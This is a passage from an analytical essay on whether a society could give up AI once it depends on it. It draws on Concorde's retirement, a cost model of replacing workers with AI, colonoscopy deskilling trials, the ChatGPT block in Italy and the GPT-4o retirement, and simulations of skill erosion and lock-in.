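If one country withdrew AI, that could encourage others to keep using it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might end up being those where people had the least influence. But competition can also make a withdrawal spread. In 1973 several airlines cancelled their Concorde reservations within days of Pan American and TWA, because they had reserved mainly to keep up with rivals. Companies that buy AI only for that reason might also drop it quickly if the leaders did, but companies that save money with AI would want to keep it whatever their rivals did.

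### Stopping when it no longer pays, and stopping because it is dangerous

The most important difference is the reason for withdrawal. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, have a model that helps to show why. In it, a company gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, including a charge for risk. It chooses AI when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C is the direct cost of using a person and R is the risk that comes with it, such as mistakes or staff leaving. C′ and R′ are the same quantities for AI, whose risks are unreliability, legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation. λ measures how much the company cares about risk.

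Here is an example with invented figures for one task:

| | Direct cost | Charge for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | £100 | £5 | £105 |
| AI | £20 | £10 | £30 |

The company saves £75 by using AI. It would go back to the person only if the charge for AI's risks rose from £10 to more than £85, or the person's direct cost fell below £25.

Banerjee and Singh show that once AI is cheaper for a task, a company will not go back to using a person as long as AI's costs do not rise and the costs of using people and the rules stay the same. This follows almost directly from their assumptions. More usefully, they list what could bring people back: more skilled workers, greater risks from AI, new regulations, or significant costs of switching. They conclude that "irreversibility is not absolute". Their model describes what a cost-cutting company should do, and they do not test it on companies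 that have tried to go back.

In this model, a small change in costs alters the decision only when the two options are close. Concorde's retirement fits easily, because its costs rose and its revenue fell when it was already near break-even.

Concorde's retirement therefore doesn't contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who do not claim that companies would keep AI systems that lose money. If customers stopped paying for a chatbot, its owner would presumably close it, but that would tell us little about whether people can give up AI that is still useful.

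If AI were withdrawn for safety, the company would be giving it up while it still saved money. In the example, the company would lose the £75 it saves on every task, every year. The model includes only the risks that the company bears itself, so the company might not count the danger as a cost. If AI harmed the public and the company did not have to pay, its total cost would still be £30. The company would count that harm only if a law or the threat of being sued made it pay.

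If a government required people to do at least 30 per cent of the tasks, the average cost would rise from £30 to £52.50. Banerjee and Singh show that a company for which AI is cheaper would employ people for only the required 30 per cent. It would also save £75 each time it broke the rule without getting caught.

Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. Shu and Wei likewise argue that pressure to save time and money gradually weakens human checks on AI. Concorde's retirement, by contrast, needed no enforcement because the airlines wanted to stop losing money.

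The airlines kept Concorde through the years when they said it made a profit and retired it when it was losing money, which suggests that they retired it for financial reasons. Some people thought there were other reasons. Smith, who blamed a loss of ambition, wrote in 2003 that running Concorde had arguably never really been about making money. If he were right, its retirement would be more like a deliberate choice to live without a useful technology.

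### Would withdrawing AI have to be so drastic?

The comparison so far assumes that a society would give up AI altogether. A defender of the Concorde argument could reply that a real withdrawal would probably be partial, that people could go back to an older AI model, or that an accident could make them willing to stop.

A withdrawal could be partial. For example, a government could ban AI from deciding court cases but allow other uses. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that heavy regulation can stop a technology in one industry while the rest of society moves forward. It gives the example that someone in 1978 would have been surprised to learn that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. This overstates the halt, since many reactors already under construction opened in the 1980s, but American companies did stop ordering new ones for decades.

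Electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead, so their customers still had power. A partial withdrawal of AI would also work best where people had another way of doing the job and the government could check that companies were complying. This supports a weaker conclusion than the strong reading, because people would still use AI for everything else. A partial withdrawal may not stop gradual disempowerment either, since Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence in one area, such as the economy, leads to losing it in others.

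Going back to an older model would make the loss much smaller. If last year's model cost £45 per task in the example, including its risks, the company would lose £15 a task instead of £75 by replacing this year's faulty model with it. This works when the fault is in one particular model, provided the company has kept the old one and tested the switch. It does little for people who have lost influence over their government or employer, because the older model is still AI and they would still depend on it.

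Concorde's own history best supports the reply about accidents. The aircraft was grounded in August 2000 for safety reasons, while British Airways still saw a future for the service, and passengers managed without Concorde for fifteen months.

But the grounding was temporary. Regulators had also grounded the Comet and the DC-10, and both returned to service, the Comet in a redesigned version. People may accept a safety ban more easily if they expect it to end. Airlines later retired Concorde for commercial reasons, so it isn't an example of a society permanently giving up a profitable service for safety.

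For regulators to act, an accident also has to be visible and its cause traceable. Regulators could ground Concorde because investigators had found a burst tyre and a ruptured fuel tank. A serious accident with an AI system might lead to a similar ban on that system.

Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event. Kulveit and colleagues describe many small changes, each of which makes sense to the people who make it. Sahoo argues that governments already pay too much attention to visible crises and too little to slow problems, which suggests they would miss this one. The reply therefore holds for sudden accidents but is weakest for the danger that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

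### What people say they would accept

In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. About 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

That is strong support for caution, but it does not show that people would give up AI they already use. Slower development means waiting longer for better systems, which most people would hardly notice. The survey also had no question about giving up anything specific, such as their chatbot or a cheaper service. A fairer test would be whether people would accept a particular loss, such as waiting an extra week for a medical result, in return for a particular reduction in risk.

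What people say can also differ from what they do. Robert McNamara became a regular on Concorde after opposing an American equivalent. Similarly, people who tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down may keep using AI every day.

Their answers may still be sincere. One person who stops using AI loses its benefits and makes almost no difference to how fast companies develop it. A rule that applied to everyone would have a much larger effect, so someone could reasonably support it while still using AI until it came into force. People are therefore probably more willing to accept such a rule than their daily use of AI suggests, but less willing than the polls suggest.

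## What has happened when AI systems were taken away from people who relied on them?

Some doctors have had to work without AI after getting used to it, and researchers have counted how much they found with and without its help. In polls, people can only imagine losing AI.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the pictures and marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers measure doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because a higher rate is associated with better prevention of cancer.

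### Doctors in Poland found less without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

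Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients on days without AI, or 22.4 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27 years in the job. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

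Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients at different times of year, which weakens their comparison. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could still explain the fall.

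The missed growths may also have been the less dangerous ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring on their own, but there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the most serious cases.

Doctors at the Polish centres still had the software on other days, so the study shows how they worked on a day without AI, but not whether they would have recovered if the software had been withdrawn permanently.

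### A Norwegian trial found no lasting change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the actual withdrawal of AI. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory result.

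| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps while they had AI. They appeared to keep more than half of that gain after losing it, mostly because the three with the lowest starting detection rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5 per cent of examinations before AI and 38.8 per cent after it. After adjusting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either direction.

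The trial's results don't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors. Their rate was 28.3 per cent at the start, and the estimate is compatible with a final rate anywhere between about 23 and 31 per cent. A fall as large as the Polish one would be just outside that range, though the two studies counted different things.

The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had paid it little attention, removing it would have made little difference. In the less experienced group, continued learning might have hidden a loss of skill. About 17 months separated their first and last phases on average, although the researchers found no clear effect of time. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped to separate skill loss from learning, but the trial had none.

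The Norwegian trial is the better test of withdrawal because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. It makes the Polish result look less like a general rule, but it doesn't rule out that some doctors come to depend on the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, called that study's result "a reassuring signal".

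### Losing a skill and never learning it

Other experiments have tested people soon after they used AI. Bastani and colleagues gave school pupils unrestricted use of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for four 90-minute maths sessions. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the pupils then scored 17 per cent lower than a comparison group on an exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores did not fall.

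*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while AI was helping them, but could do worse afterwards on their own. Frigerio and colleagues caution that such experiments do not show whether the effect lasts.

The pupils probably hadn't learned the maths, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost some of a skill they already had. If AI were taken away, experienced workers might get their old skill back with practice, but people who had trained with AI from the start would have to learn the job. A workplace where most people had trained before AI arrived would therefore probably cope better than the same workplace a generation later.

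None of these studies followed people who had depended on AI for many years, and chatbots have been in wide use only since the end of 2022.

### When a regulator or a company withdrew a chatbot

Governments and companies have also taken chatbots away from the public. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because of privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data. Some Italians got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country.

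ChatGPT was only four months old when OpenAI blocked it in Italy, so Italians could go back to the methods they had used the previous autumn. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether people who depended on AI would accept losing it. It does show how hard it is for one country to enforce a withdrawal while neighbouring countries still have the service.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, for commercial reasons, removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, even though they still had a chatbot and the new model scored higher on most tests. Some missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and others had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which it could do quickly because it still had the model. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users protested again.

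The people who complained valued the older model's way of talking, so GPT-5 was not an equivalent replacement for them. Users may therefore resist a withdrawal even when their work would not suffer. The 2025 protest worked because OpenAI could easily satisfy it. A company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would find it harder to bring it back.

Neither episode shows how people would respond to a general withdrawal of AI. The Italian block was short and easy to get around, and GPT-4o's users could switch to a newer model.

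### How a period of cheap AI could leave lasting dependence

Nobody has yet withdrawn AI from a society that depends on it, so several researchers have built mathematical models of what might happen. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large group of people doing the same kind of task, either alone or with AI.

Work done alone is worth as much as the person's skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Work done with AI is worth b, whoever does it. People's skills change according to how they work:

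- working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- using AI: ds/dt = −λs

The number λ sets how fast skills change. In Lambiotte's main example it is 0.2 per unit of time, and he suggests thinking of a unit as about a week. At that rate, someone who starts fully skilled and then relies on AI keeps 37 per cent of the skill after five weeks, 14 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after 17.

Now and then each person looks at someone else and may copy their choice to use AI or not, but cannot copy their skill. The chance of copying is 0.5 + 0.4 × (the other person's result − one's own), so people tend to copy those who do better. In this example, 2 per cent of decisions are random experiments.

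Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, and the price of AI then falls for a while:

1. At first nearly everyone works alone and is close to fully skilled, so their work is worth almost 1. A few people try AI, but others have little reason to copy them.
2. The low price raises the value of AI-assisted work to 1.2. AI users now do better than experts, and more and more people copy them.
3. The skills of everyone who has switched begin to fade.
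4. The price goes back up, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 again. Someone who returns to working alone may have a skill of only 0.1. An AI user who sees this person copies them with a probability of 0.3, whereas the person goes back to AI with a probability of 0.7.
5. Most people who try to return therefore give up before they have relearned the skill, and the group stays with AI. Its work is now worth about 0.6, when it was once worth almost 1.

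Lambiotte ran this simulation 20 times for each length of the cheap period, with 10,000 people in each run. Lambiotte counted a group as staying with AI if more than half of its members still used it 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, after the price had risen. When AI was cheap for 15 weeks, the group always went back to working alone. At 16 weeks, it stayed with AI in 30 per cent of the runs, and at 17 weeks it stayed in all of them.

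When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, the group has two stable states, one with nearly everyone working alone and one with nearly everyone using AI. People would voluntarily give up AI only if its value fell below 0.48, and would take it up in the first place only if its value rose above 0.82. Between those values, the outcome depends on the group's history, an effect called hysteresis.

In the model, the faster people's skills fade, the shorter the period of cheap AI needed to trap them. With the fastest fading that Lambiotte tried, 11 weeks were enough, and with the slowest it took 37. But how low AI's value must fall before people return depends almost entirely on how fast they relearn. Training for people who want to go back could therefore make it easier for the whole group to return, even if everyone forgot just as quickly.

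### Why some models make the trap look weaker

Frigerio and colleagues built a similar model but added the assumption that the more people use AI, the more alike their work becomes and the less each piece is worth. If this effect is strong enough, the trap disappears and the group settles on a mix of people who use AI and people who do not.

Frigerio and colleagues first gave everyone the group's average skill. People then switched to AI when its baseline value rose past 0.925 and switched back only when it fell to 0.325. When each person instead had their own skill, which changed about as fast as people changed their habits, the two thresholds were 0.96 and 0.79, so AI's value had to fall much less before people switched back.

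The gap narrowed because people who had kept working alone stayed good at it, and others could see that they did well. This makes it easier for the group to return to working without AI, but it can also split the group into highly skilled people who work alone and unskilled people who depend on AI. A society could avoid the trap and still end up with very unequal skills.

Lambiotte also found that a group's average skill is a poor guide to whether it will keep using AI. One set of simulations started with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. When the people working alone held much of the skill, the group went back to working without AI, but when AI users held most of it, everyone ended up using AI. The same amount of skill had about three times as much influence when it belonged to someone still working alone. Concorde lost its equivalent of these people when its engineers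 and crews retired or moved on.

### Would people recover if AI disappeared?

In Lambiotte's and Frigerio's models, people stay with AI because it is still available and gives better results than their faded skills. If a government managed to withdraw it completely, everyone would have to practise, so the first weeks would be hard but the loss of skill would be temporary. With Lambiotte's example numbers, someone who had lost all their skill would recover 63 per cent of it in five weeks and 86 per cent in ten.

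Other researchers assume that relearning is harder. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they build up by diagnosing, experimenting and correcting mistakes. Rebuilding it takes mentors, established routines and some existing ability. In the model, if AI does too much of the problem-solving for too long, the ability falls below a threshold and does not recover when the AI is taken away, unless people get retraining or some other help.

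In Battu's main example, however, the threshold is very low. The ability normally settles at about 95 per cent of its maximum, and if AI were withdrawn, it would recover without help from any level above about 5 per cent. Different numbers would put the threshold elsewhere, and Battu chose these to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe a real profession.

*The enrichment paradox* makes a similar assumption, that people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. It concludes that a society which handed over a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. That is hard to believe for ordinary skills, because beginners often learn from nothing if they have a teacher. The assumption makes more sense for a whole profession that has lost its teachers, manuals and training schemes.

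The models therefore differ on whether people can relearn a skill once nearly everyone has lost it, which is the question that matters most for a withdrawal. All of them describe what would follow from assumed rules and numbers. Lambiotte did not fit his model to any data, and Frigerio and colleagues say their results are not forecasts. *The enrichment paradox* does use data, but in most fields it sets the speed of forgetting from a single measurement, which leaves no data to test the model. For medicine, it used the fall in the Polish study, whereas the Norwegian trial, which found no clear loss, would give a speed close to zero.

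### Regular work without AI

The simplest remedy is to make people do some of their work without AI so they keep the skill. *The enrichment paradox* estimates the effect by simulating 100 people who use an AI rated 0.9 on a scale where a fully skilled person is 1.

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
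| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the simulation, one day a week without AI leaves people with 92 per cent more skill than no rule at all, but that baseline is so low that they would still have less than a third of full skill. Two days a week would leave them with only about half. The simulation also switches the AI off at random 5 per cent of the time, so the people in the first row get a little practice too.

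The same simulation suggests that people would keep more skill with an unreliable AI than with a perfect one. Average skill fell to 0.127 with an AI that never failed, but only to 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time, because people had to do the work themselves during the failures. Planned practice would be safer than waiting for breakdowns, since an organisation can choose tasks where a slow or mistaken answer does little harm.

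The Polish study gives reason to doubt this remedy. In the months after AI arrived, its doctors did almost half their examinations without the software (648 of 1,382), yet their detection rate without AI still seems to have fallen by about a fifth. If AI caused the fall, practising one day in five may protect skills much less than the simulation suggests. Alternatively, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when they didn't have the software. In that case, practice alone might not be enough, and they might need feedback on what they had missed.

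The way people use AI may matter as much as how often they work without it. The pupils who got hints instead of answers did not fall behind, and Battu argues that software could strengthen users' skills by making them diagnose a problem before it shows them an answer. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI that lets users keep enough of their skill eliminates the trap.

Employers may still be reluctant to pay for practice. Work would slow straight away, while much of the benefit would come later and go to other employers or the public. Similarly, in Battu's model, people use more AI than is best for society because they do not count the full value of the skills they are losing. A rule for a whole profession would spread the cost more evenly. Aviation has a mild version of such a rule, since the FAA recommends that airline pilots regularly fly by hand, according to *The enrichment paradox*.
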